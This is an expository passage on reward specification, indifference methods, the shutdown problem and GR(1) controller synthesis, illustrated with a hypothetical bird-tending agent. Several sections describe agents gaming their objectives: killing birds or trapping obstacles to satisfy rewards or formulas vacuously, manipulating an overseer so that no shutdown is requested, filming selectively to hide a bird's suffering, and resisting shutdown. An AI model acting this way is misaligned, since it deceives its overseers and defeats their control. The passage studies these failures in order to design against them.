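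*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has an even chance of ending everything before the agent gets the reward. The first step has a weight of one half, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes playing safe worth −2 and taking the risk worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

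Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this result as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, instead of growing more powerful. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own risk.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the shortfall in AIXI's beliefs should count as death, since it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. A pessimistic agent could then assume the worst possible rewards after that point and would have no reason to seek it out. But they don't think ignorance by itself justifies pessimism. Under either interpretation, someone has to decide what the missing future is worth. The warden's designer has an easier task, because the warden keeps operating after a bird dies and its reward function can assign that state an explicit value.

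### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often add a constant to every reward, for instance to make all the numbers positive. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this doesn't change the ranking of policies if all episodes from a given start state have the same length, or if no episode ever ends. In those cases the constant adds the same amount to every return from that state. But if the agent can affect when the episode ends, a positive constant adds more to long episodes than to short ones. In their example, an agent on a grid loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If it gains 1 for each step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

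The table shows how the warden's returns change when the designer adds a constant to the original reward, which is −1 for a sick day and 0 for any other day.

| Constant added | Does the episode end when the bird dies? | Cure in five days | Kill | Leave sick forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | −4.10 | −1 | −10 |
| 1 | No | 5.90 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 15.90 | 19 | 10 |
| 0 | Yes | −4.10 | −1 | −10 |
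| 1 | Yes | 5.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 15.90 | 1 | 10 |

If the episode continues after the bird's death, killing the bird is the best option by 3.10, whatever constant is added to the reward at every step. If the episode ends with the bird's death, the constant determines whether the bird lives, even if the designer sees it as a matter of convenience. Adding 1 makes curing the best option, and adding 2 also makes the warden keep an incurable bird alive.

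The constant can also be arbitrary when software learns a reward from people's preferences. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of equal length, and the software looks for rewards whose totals explain their choices. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the comparisons contain no information about the constant. When Freire and colleagues ran an algorithm of this kind on their three-state tests, it kept the random reward it had started with, so some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding steps with 0 reward after an episode ends, which gives the other rewards a fixed point of comparison.

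In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) tested how subtracting a constant from every reward affects simulated robots. In one task, the agent has to balance a double pendulum. Its average score was 5,500.9 with the usual zero after termination. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward to make them all negative, the score fell to 35.6, because the agent kept repeating the same failure. Failing quickly may have been the best policy for the altered reward. Kobayashi writes that such a constant shouldn't change the best policy in theory, but Knox and colleagues show that this theory doesn't cover tasks in which the agent can end the episode.

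The same thing happened on a real robot with five joints, which had to swing from a bar. Its rewards were always negative, and the episode ended if a motor drew more than one ampere. When Kobayashi set the value after termination to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. Kobayashi's remedy is to set that value low, whatever the range of the rewards. Only the robot trained this way learned to swing, although Kobayashi ran just three trials of each method. In the pendulum task with negative rewards, the remedy raised the average score from 35.6 to 6,019.9.

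Another common adjustment, potential-based reward shaping, can look like a penalty for death without acting as one. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds γ times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential to each reward. Suppose the potential is 5 while the fifth bird is alive and 0 once it is dead. Killing the bird then lowers the reward by an extra 5. But each day with the bird alive also lowers it by 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and those reductions add up to 5 over time after discounting, so killing keeps its advantage of 3.10. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shaping never changes the best policies in tasks that continue forever, and that the same holds in tasks with episodes if every terminal state has a potential of 0. Designers therefore use shaping to speed up learning without changing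 the goal. To change what the warden does about death, a designer has to change the underlying reward.

### When the penalty is too large

A designer who has seen a warden kill curable birds may respond with a very large penalty for killing. With a penalty of 100, killing the fifth bird returns −101 and leaving it sick forever returns −10. The warden will therefore keep the bird alive even if it is incurable and in agony and its owner would have had it put down on the first day.

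To see how large a penalty is reasonable, suppose the warden loses s for each day of a bird's illness, where s runs from 0 for a well bird to 1 for a bird in agony. With γ = 0.9, killing an incurable bird that would otherwise live indefinitely saves 9s, so the warden kills it if 9s is greater than the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 makes the warden kill incurable birds with s above 0.5. A penalty of 100 would require s to be above 11, which is impossible on this scale.

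A one-off penalty also gives the wrong result for birds that are close to death. Suppose the penalty is 6. The warden will kill an incurable bird in agony that would otherwise live for years, since this avoids a loss of 9. But if the bird has only ten days left, killing it avoids a loss of only 5.51, so the warden lets it suffer until it dies. Many owners would want to end the bird's pain in both cases.

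A daily penalty for the bird's absence avoids this problem. If the penalty is 0.5, the warden can compare it with s, the penalty the bird's illness would have brought that day. Killing an incurable bird earns more reward if s stays above 0.5 and less if it stays below, whatever the discount factor and however long the bird has left. The designer can therefore ask the owner how ill an incurable bird would have to be before they would rather it were dead, and set the penalty for absence to match. If the owner would never want a bird put down, the designer needs a rule that gives the bird's existence absolute priority.

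Even without a penalty, a reward for keeping something alive can cause the same error. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) considers rewarding software that controls hospital ventilators for good final outcomes at every step instead of once at the end. This typically leads an agent to prefer longer episodes, because it collects the reward more times. The researchers judged this acceptable for a reward based on ventilator-free days, which shrinks to zero as the episode gets longer, but unsuitable for one based on survival, which doesn't shrink.

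Total health has this flaw as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the sickest living bird contributes at least as much as a dead one, so the warden never has a reason to put a bird down. The designer can correct this by moving the zero to the point at which the owner would rather an incurable bird were dead. If that point is a health of 0.3, the designer subtracts 0.3 a day for each living bird. A well bird then contributes 0.7 a day, the fifth bird contributes −0.1 while it is sick, and a dead bird still contributes 0. The fifth bird's share of the return is:

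- Cure: −0.1 × 4.0951 + 0.7 × 5.9049 = 3.72
- Kill: −0.1
- Leave sick forever: −0.1 / 0.1 = −1

The warden now cures the bird if it can and puts it down if it can't.

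## Making a reward conditional without giving a reason to change the condition

A designer may want the warden to do one job while the sick bird is alive and another if it dies. Suppose the bird needs quiet to recover, and the aviary roof needs noisy repairs. The designer rewards the warden for keeping the aviary quiet (R₀) if the bird is alive tomorrow morning, and for repairing the roof (R₁) if it is dead. Over the season the warden can earn 6 under R₀ and 10 under R₁.

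The bird's illness comes to a crisis tonight. Without treatment it has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and medicine is certain to save it. If q is the chance that the bird survives, the warden expects

6q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 4q

This comes to 6 if the warden gives the medicine, 6.8 if it does nothing and 10 if it kills the bird. Nobody meant to reward the bird's death, but repairing the roof earns more than keeping quiet, and the warden can choose which branch applies. If the repairs earned only 3, the warden would have an incentive to keep the bird alive and might obstruct an owner who had decided to put it down.

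### Conditions an agent can rig

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes events whose probability an agent can influence from those it can't. It represents an event by an indicator, which gives the probability that the event happened for each complete history of what the agent observes and does. An event is unriggable if, at every point, the expected value of its indicator is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable. For example, "the bird is alive tomorrow" is riggable, but "the bird hatched in spring" is not.

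A reward is conditional on an event if it equals a particular reward function in every history where the event definitely happened. A compound reward weights several reward functions by the indicators of their events. With I as the indicator for the first branch, it is

I × R₀ + (1 − I) × R₁

The definition allows only unriggable events, because an agent that could change the weights would have a reason to do so. The designer of the two-branch reward used this formula with a riggable event.

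Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It loses 1 point for asking to see an attendee's ID, and 1 point if a human, who checks one attendee in a hundred at random, finds that it gave a wristband to a minor or refused one to an adult. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half the attendees are adults, and two-thirds of attendees appear to be in their actual age group. Giving wristbands only to people who look adult earns about 0.50 points per attendee. Giving them to everyone, including minors, earns 0.99, so the robot does that.

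### Five indifference methods

Indifference methods change the reward so that an agent gains nothing by influencing a chosen event. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe five.

The simplest method is to use a compound reward with a condition the agent can't influence. If the designer rewards quiet in wet springs and repairs in dry ones, and 80 percent of springs are wet, the warden's expected reward is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 whatever it does to the bird. But the job no longer depends on whether the bird is alive.

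A policy counterfactual turns a riggable condition into a related unriggable one. The designer replaces "the bird is alive" with "the bird would be alive if the warden had followed a default policy", such as leaving it alone. To compute the new indicator, the software estimates from the history how likely each starting state was, then calculates the chance of survival from each state under the default. The warden's actual policy affects neither step. Suppose 80 percent of sick birds have a mild strain, which they survive untreated, and the rest have a severe strain, which kills them without medicine. The condition then amounts to "the bird had the mild strain". If a swab identifies the strain by morning, the warden again expects 6.8 whether it treats the bird, leaves it or kills it.

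The default doesn't have to be a good policy. The concert robot's default is to check everyone's ID, which would earn −1, but using this default turns the condition into "this person is an adult". The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

The drawback is that the reward depends on whether the bird would have died without medicine, even if the bird is alive. If medicine saves a bird with the severe strain, the repair branch applies, and the warden hammers on the roof while the bird recovers below. The warden may also have a reason to withhold medicine to find out whether the condition holds. Without the swab, a treated bird survives either way and the strain stays unknown, so the warden's best option is to keep quiet, with an expected reward of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If it withholds the medicine, it learns the strain from whether the bird dies, and its expected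 reward is 6.8.

A causal counterfactual makes the warden's job depend on whether the bird is actually alive. The designer counts the reward only in cases where the agent could not have affected the outcome, and makes sure that the agent can't tell those cases from the rest. Suppose there is a 0.8 percent chance that a vet is secretly guarding the bird tonight and will keep it alive whatever the warden does, and a 0.2 percent chance that a hidden heart defect will kill it regardless. R₀ counts only in the first case and R₁ only in the second, so the warden's expected reward is 0.008 × 6 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.068 whatever it does tonight. If the bird is alive in the morning, the warden can earn reward only in the vet case, so it keeps quiet. If the bird is dead, it can earn reward only in the defect case, so it repairs the roof. This works as long as both cases remain possible. A warden that had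 searched the aviary and found no vet would have no reason to keep quiet for a living bird.

Effective disbelief makes an agent act as if some unriggable event could never happen. The designer pays a constant reward if the event happens, so the agent's actions can't change its reward in that case, and it plans only for the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to a gambler whose payoff is fixed if a coin lands heads, and who would bet on tails at any odds. Suppose the owner has a 1 percent chance of watching a recording of the night, and deducts 5 if it shows the warden killing the bird. The expected deduction is 0.05, so killing is still worth 9.95. If the designer pays a constant 0 whenever the owner doesn't watch, the warden acts as if the owner always watches. Killing is then worth 5, less than leaving the bird alone. The designer can't do the same with the bird's death, because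 the warden can cause it and would have a reason to if the constant were more than 6.

The last method adds a correction to the agent's reward when one reward replaces another. The correction is what the agent would have expected under the old reward minus what it expects under the new one. When the bird dies, the warden receives a correction of 6 − 10 = −4, so its total is 10 − 4 = 6, the same as if the bird had lived. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe this method for a change at a set time. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the version that researchers call utility indifference, in which an event such as a shutdown instruction triggers the change.

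The payment has to match the agent's own expectations. If the warden discovers a faster way to mend the roof and expects 12 from it, it gains 2 by killing the bird, even with a payment of −4. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction. They suggest leaving a small part of the new reward uncancelled to make the correction more stable. If that part is 1 percent, killing the bird is worth 6.1, so the warden again has a weak reason to kill it.

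The table shows what the warden expects from each act as it decides what to do tonight.

| Reward | Give medicine | Leave alone | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches, no correction | 6 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Condition set by the weather | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Policy counterfactual, with the swab | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Causal counterfactual | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Effective disbelief in an unwatched night | 6 | 6.8 | 5 |
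| Corrective payment | 6 | 6 | 6 |

### No reason to kill and none to save

None of these rewards gives the warden a reason to use the medicine. Where the three acts are worth the same, any small penalty or saving determines which one the warden chooses. It leaves the bird alone if giving the medicine takes 0.1 in effort, and kills the bird if its death saves 0.2 in feeding. Under effective disbelief, the warden doesn't kill the bird, but it still prefers neglect to treatment because the owner deducts nothing for neglect.

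Researchers developed these methods mainly for off switches, which they want the agent neither to press nor to block. An owner rarely wants the warden to be neutral about whether a bird lives, but might want it to be neutral about whether the bird is given to a neighbour. If the bird is given away, a corrective reward equal to what the warden would have received for keeping it leaves the warden no reason to encourage or obstruct the gift.

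### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A designer can look for this kind of incentive before choosing numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its reward. They define an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the agent's effect on that variable would change its expected reward even with its other effects held fixed. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

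The diagram for the two-branch reward has this chain:

what the warden does tonight → whether the bird is alive → which branch applies → reward

"Whether the bird is alive" lies on the chain, so the warden may have a reason to control it. Under the policy counterfactual, the arrow into "which branch applies" comes from the bird's strain instead. Tonight's act has no effect on the strain, so that chain is gone. The designer still has to check for other chains, because an unriggable condition doesn't help if a branch itself rewards removal. For example, if R₀ also subtracts a point for each sick bird, an arrow runs straight from the bird's health to the reward, and the warden can again gain by killing the bird.

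With a corrective payment, the chain from the bird's death to the reward remains, and the warden is indifferent only because the +4 and −4 cancel. The diagram doesn't show amounts, so the designer can't use it to check that they cancel. The designer can still see from it that the warden's indifference depends on the payment being the right size.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a click-maximizing system like Stuart Russell's social-media feed, and find that posts can affect clicks by changing the user's opinions. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the original user predicts. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, provided that the model's predictions don't reflect the influence of earlier posts.

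The test covers one decision at a time and requires the designer to know what causes what. It also detects only effects that are useful to the agent. For example, a warden with no incentive to control whether the birds live may still poison them with roofing fumes as a side effect.

### An agent that obeys and manipulates

*Human Control* gives a counterexample that relies on side effects of this kind. A system first decides whether to manipulate a human overseer, and later whether to shut down. The human is equally likely to want it to shut down or to carry on. They ask for a shutdown exactly when they want one, unless the system has manipulated them, in which case they may fail to ask. Manipulation also raises the reward the system expects when nobody asks it to shut down.

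In this example, a system with utility indifference obeys every instruction, but it manipulates the human first. Utility indifference removes any reason to manipulate the human to avoid a shutdown request, but the system still does so because manipulation brings a higher ordinary reward. As a by-product, the human doesn't request a shutdown. The human's average utility is −1/4, so letting the system run is no better for them than shutting it down.

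The same could happen with an owner who decides each month whether to have a suffering bird put down. Suppose the warden is indifferent to the decision and carries it out faithfully, but also earns reward when the owner enjoys its daily videos. It films the sick bird only in the bird's better moments, so the owner never learns how ill the bird is and never orders it put down.

Carey and Everitt show that a variant called causal indifference fails in the same example, although it corrects another fault. An agent with utility indifference plans as if the event will not happen, so it doesn't prepare for it. Suppose the warden needs tools to repair the roof and must buy them today at a cost of 1. If it buys them, it ends up with 5 whether or not the bird dies. If it doesn't and the bird dies, the repairs are worth nothing, the corrective payment becomes 6 − 0 = 6, and the warden still gets 6.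 So it never buys tools. Causal indifference instead adds a plan's scores in two worlds, one where something outside the agent's control keeps the bird alive and one where it kills the bird. Buying tools then scores 5 + 9 = 14, and not buying them scores 6 + 0 = 6.

Carey and Everitt propose stricter requirements. The agent must shut down when told to. It must ensure that the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing is expected to be worse for them. And shutting it down must do no harm on average, which rules out agents that make themselves indispensable, such as a warden that trains the birds to eat only from its hand. They prove that an agent meeting all the requirements gives the human at least a neutral level of utility on average. Checking the last two requires knowing what is good for the human, as they acknowledge, and a designer who could write that down could simply make it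 the goal.

### Preferences that depend on being asked

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that agents would resist shutdown as readily as this literature assumes. He challenges a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. The two-branch warden likewise prevents or causes the bird's death, depending on which branch it prefers.

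Thorstad replies that the theorem describes unconditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but when he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it and does. An artificial agent might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and if the agent cares about human wishes, whether it obeys will also matter to it.

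This is a fair account of what such an agent does once someone has asked, but it is less helpful about what the agent does beforehand. A dog that drops things on request may still learn to eat them out of sight, and a warden that would stop the repairs if the owner asked could do them while the owner is away. Thorstad's own statement of the problem requires agents not to prevent requests, so a conditional preference to obey solves only part of it. His argument also relies on the agent caring about what people want. That may be true of some systems, but the warden cares only if its designer has made that part of the reward.

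### Refusing to compare worlds with and without the bird

Thornley's own proposal is to build agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter life for themselves. They may prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards this in 2026, in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewards an agent for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it has. It also rewards neutrality, which is

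−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. Neutrality is highest when every possible length is equally likely, and the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it to reach more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

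For an agent that looks after birds, the corresponding rule would be to have no preference between outcomes with different numbers of living birds. This has one advantage over indifference. A small bonus is enough to make an indifferent warden kill a bird, but a warden that refuses to compare the two outcomes won't prefer the bird's death even if the roof repairs are worth 1,000. For the same reason, it won't prefer giving the bird medicine, however cheap the medicine is.

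The rule also leaves open what the warden does when it has no preference. Training it for neutrality would be a bad way to settle this. With five birds, neutrality is highest when every number of survivors from zero to five is equally likely. On average 2.5 birds would then survive, and the chance of all five surviving would be about 17 percent. People may accept an agent choosing its own lifespan at random if they need to be able to switch it off, but nobody would want a warden to choose at random how many birds survive.

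### Fixing the condition at the start

A designer can also base the condition on something that has already happened, such as "every bird alive on day one". Nothing the warden does later can change which birds those were, so the condition is unriggable. This secures only the "if" half of the goal, and as with goals over time, the other half must still require something that only a living bird can meet.

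Suppose the warden earns 6 if the fifth bird, which was alive on day one, is alive and well at the end of the season, and 0 otherwise. Giving the bird medicine is then worth 6, leaving it alone is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and killing it is worth 0. Unlike the indifferent warden, this one has a reason to save the bird.

The fixed list leaves out chicks that hatch later, which Frick's "ever exists" would include. If the designer adds each chick when it hatches, the warden can manipulate the list by controlling which eggs hatch. Suppose the warden gets a reward of 1 for a chick that does well and −1 for one that doesn't, and a chick has a 40 percent chance of doing well with good care. The expected reward from a new chick is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the warden breaks the egg. If the reward for failure is 0 instead, the expected reward is 0.4, and the warden breeds as many chicks as it can. A corrective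 reward at hatching, of 0.2 in the first case or −0.4 in the second, makes the warden indifferent to whether the egg hatches. The warden still gains by looking after the chick, because the correction doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

A fixed date also does nothing to protect the birds before that date. If a warden knows that the owner will count the birds tomorrow and that fewer birds will mean less work, it can get rid of some of them tonight.

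### Landowners and a protected woodpecker

People have responded in much this way to a condition they could rig. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to damage a protected species' habitat, but only on land where the species lives. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, and sometimes in pines 40 to 70 years old. Under guidelines issued in 1985, a private landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. A landowner with no woodpeckers could legally avoid the restriction by cutting the trees before any arrived.

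Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, model the choice. Let p be the chance that woodpeckers move in and officials find them, V the value of the timber, A what the land could still earn under the restrictions, and c the cost of cutting early. An owner who cares only about income cuts early when

p(V − A) > c

For example, with timber worth $100,000, other income of $20,000 and a 10 percent chance of restrictions, the owner cuts early if doing so costs less than $8,000.

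To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, made in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had harvested 385 of the plots by the second survey. For each plot, Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, as a measure of how likely the birds were to move in. They then estimated how the count affected the chance of harvest, controlling for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

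For a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles, the estimated chance of harvest over the period was 44.1 percent. With 171 colonies, the average for the area where the birds were most common, it was 50.9 percent. In a separate analysis, owners in such areas harvested 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier than owners in areas with few colonies. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners made large changes than that all made small ones. One owner, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

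Colonies within 10 and 15 miles had statistically significant effects, but those within 5 miles did not. One possible reason is that some of the closest plots already had woodpeckers, so their owners weren't allowed to cut. The study is observational, and the colonies were concentrated in the Sandhills region, so regional differences that the controls missed might explain part of the result. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it.

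Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed enough forest for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. They couldn't tell whether the Act reduced habitat overall, because it also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting.

In 1995 the government introduced an arrangement called Safe Harbor, which in effect fixes the condition at the start. An owner agrees to protect the woodpeckers already on the land, and in return faces no new restrictions if more arrive. The owner has no reason to keep new birds away, though no new reason to attract them either. Lueck and Michael (2004), in the draft *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s, when officials were relaxing the rules. This is only weak evidence that changing the condition changed the incentive, because the data came from a survey of owners outside the timber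 industry, and Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, had found that only industrial owners responded to the incentive.

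## Building controllers that must leave the condition achievable

Indifference methods remove the warden's gain from changing a condition. A designer can instead forbid the warden to make the condition impossible, whatever it would gain by doing so. Computer scientists have worked out a rule of this kind for reactive synthesis, where the formula from which software builds a program usually has the form

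assumption → guarantee

The assumption describes how the program's surroundings, called the environment, behave, and the guarantee describes what the program must deliver in return. Suppose the warden puts the sick bird's medicine in a feeder. The warden can't treat a bird that never comes, so the designer writes "if the sick bird comes to the feeder again and again, it gets its medicine again and again". Here "again and again" means infinitely often, so however long the program has run, the event will happen at least once more. Many designers use a class of formulas called GR(1), built largely from requirements like these, because software can solve them fairly quickly.

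The warden can satisfy the formula by supplying the medicine or by killing the bird, which then never returns to the feeder. Synthesis software accepts a program that does either. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the one that kills the bird to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, then injures a player in the last few minutes.

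### A robot in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example in which a standard tool, slugs, produces a program of this kind. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Robot's goal | | Obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | Obstacle's goal and starting cell | | Robot's goal and starting cell |

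Walls separate the two rows on the left and right, so the only way up or down is through the middle. Each turn, the obstacle moves first, by at most one cell. The robot sees where it went and then also moves by at most one cell. Neither can enter an occupied cell. The specification assumes that the obstacle visits both of its goals again and again, and guarantees that the robot does the same with its own. Without the assumption, the obstacle could block the robot by staying in the middle forever.

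The designer has this strategy in mind:

1. The robot waits in the lower right cell until the obstacle has passed through the middle to the upper row.
2. The robot moves to the lower middle cell and waits until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. The robot moves up and then left to its goal.
4. Both return to the lower row in the same way and start again.

If the obstacle sets off at once, the program from slugs also makes the robot wait for the obstacle to reach the upper row. The robot then goes to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that goal again, so the assumption fails and the formula is true, although the robot never reaches the upper left. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot moves to the lower middle cell and stays there, trapping the obstacle in its corner.

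### Keeping the assumption achievable

Majumdar and colleagues keep the formula and add a requirement called non-conflictingness. After every finite course of events that can occur under the program, the environment must still have some way of meeting its assumption. Let L be the set of infinite runs that the program allows and A the set of runs in which the assumption holds. The requirement is

prefixes(L) = prefixes(L ∩ A)

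where a prefix is the beginning of a run. Every beginning that can occur must also be the beginning of some run in which the assumption holds. The parked robot fails this test. So would a warden that kept the sick bird alive but was never going to let it near the feeder again, because L contains only runs that fit the program's later behaviour. Vacuity detection is less demanding, since a single run in which the goal has something to apply to is enough to pass it.

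A designer can't get the same effect by adding a clause to the formula, because a formula of this kind judges each run separately. Two wardens can produce the same run, in which the sick bird never comes to the feeder. The first left the feeder open, so the bird could have come at any time, while the second locked it, so no other run was possible. Only the first warden meets the requirement. But a formula that accepts the first warden has to accept all its possible runs, including this one. Since this is the second warden's only possible run, the formula accepts the second warden too. To tell them apart, the software has to examine what else could have happened at each point.

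### What the new algorithm costs

The standard algorithm uses three nested loops to find the states from which the robot can win. It starts from the robot's goals and adds states from which the robot can force its way to those already found. It also adds states in which the robot can keep the obstacle away from one of the obstacle's goals forever, since this satisfies the formula too. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth, innermost loop that accepts one of these blocking states only if some sequence of moves by the two players leads from it to the robot's goal.

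This protects the obstacle only if the robot can't keep visiting its own goals without the obstacle visiting its goals too. Software can check whether this condition holds. If it doesn't, the designer adds the obstacle's missing goals to the robot's list. This doesn't change the formula's meaning, because "if A, then B" and "if A, then both A and B" are true in the same cases.

With d nested loops of this type and n states, the number of steps grows at worst as n to the power of d/2, rounded up. That is n² for three loops and for four, so the extra loop doesn't change the growth rate. In practice the new algorithm was often much slower, and its programs were larger:

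| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | under 1 s, 10 states | under 1 s, 46 states |
| 3 × 10 | under 1 s, 34 states | 8 s, 1,401 states |
| 3 × 20 | 21 s, 64 states | 201 s, 5,799 states |
| 63 × 2 | under 1 s, 397 states | 32 s, 14,259 states |

In all these mazes, the standard algorithm returned a program that blocked the obstacle. Majumdar and colleagues then let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that no program could block it. For the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm then took 37 seconds and produced a program with 3,926 states, while the new algorithm took 163 seconds and produced one with 6,000. Much of the earlier difference in size therefore arose because a robot that parks to block the obstacle needs little further planning.

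### Preferring that both halves hold

Bloem and colleagues compare several approaches by how they score the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores within each column matters.

| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
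| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the warden kills the sick bird, neither half holds. The standard scores rank this equal to treating the bird, the error-resilient scores rank it below treating the bird, and the cooperative scores rank it as the worst outcome.

The cooperative scores still favour breaking the assumption when that is the only way the warden can deliver its guarantee. Suppose the guarantee is a dry aviary, and the only sealant that works gives off fumes that would kill the bird. Using the sealant scores 0.75 and leaving the roof to leak scores 0.25, so the warden uses the sealant. The non-conflictingness requirement rules out the sealant regardless of the scores. If no program can meet both the formula and this requirement, the software reports this, and the designer has to decide what to give up.

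Other approaches in the review involve explicit cooperation. Assume-guarantee synthesis constructs a program for each side that must still work if the other side's program is replaced by any other that meets the same specification. Rational synthesis proposes a strategy to every participant and relies on each to follow it because no other strategy would serve that participant better. Both approaches could suit a group of robots, but they don't apply to a bird, because nobody can program it or propose a strategy to it.

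A designer could also use only assumptions that no program can falsify. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) calls an assumption ensurable if the environment can make it true whatever the program does, as long as the assumption hasn't already failed. In an aviary, "it rains again and again" is ensurable because the warden can't control the weather, but the warden can falsify "the sick bird comes to the feeder again and again" by killing the bird. For goals about something the agent can destroy, the designer will usually need an assumption that isn't ensurable, which Brenguier advises against.

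### Robots that stop trying

A controller can make an assumption false without blocking anyone. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, generated a controller for a simulated delivery robot whose attempts to move could fail. To express that repeated attempts eventually succeed, they assumed that, again and again, either no move is outstanding or a move succeeds. A failed move stays outstanding until a later attempt succeeds, so the controller could make the assumption false by never trying to move again after a failure. In part of the generated controller, the robot puts down items forever and never finishes its delivery.

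Conner and colleagues check for this twice. Before synthesis, software tests whether any program could satisfy the formula by making the assumption fail. Afterwards, it checks the finished program for groups of states that don't contain the goal and that the program can never leave. One formula for a coffee maker failed the first check, but the program built from it passed the second. Passing the second check shows only that the goal stays reachable, and the robot might still never reach it.

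Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, construct controllers that never prevent an assumption from being met, even where the specification allows it. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, combine a similar requirement with a remedy for another fault. In their example, a vacuum cleaner must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. It can satisfy this specification without visiting every room by blocking a door, which makes the assumption false. The other fault is that even if it blocks nothing, a single door that stays shut makes the assumption false, and the vacuum cleaner may then stop cleaning the other rooms too.

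The same fault would be dangerous in the aviary. If the warden only has to feed the five birds when all of them come to the feeder, it can avoid having to feed any of them by killing one.

Krishna and colleagues prepare a separate program for each set of assumptions that might hold, which would mean 32 programs for five birds. While the system runs, monitors estimate which assumptions the environment is meeting, and the system picks programs at random with probabilities based on those estimates. The researchers prove that the system almost surely settles on the right program in the long run, and in their tests this took a few hundred steps. The proof requires that the vacuum cleaner's actions don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it leaves them free to open. That is plausible for doors but much less so for birds, whose health depends on how the warden treats them.

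### The rule in the aviary

For the birds, the rule might forbid the warden from ever reaching a state from which no bird could thrive. This rules out killing all five, but it allows killing four, since the fifth could still thrive. The designer should write a separate assumption for each bird. Non-conflictingness then requires that all the assumptions can still be met together, so the warden can't kill any of the birds.

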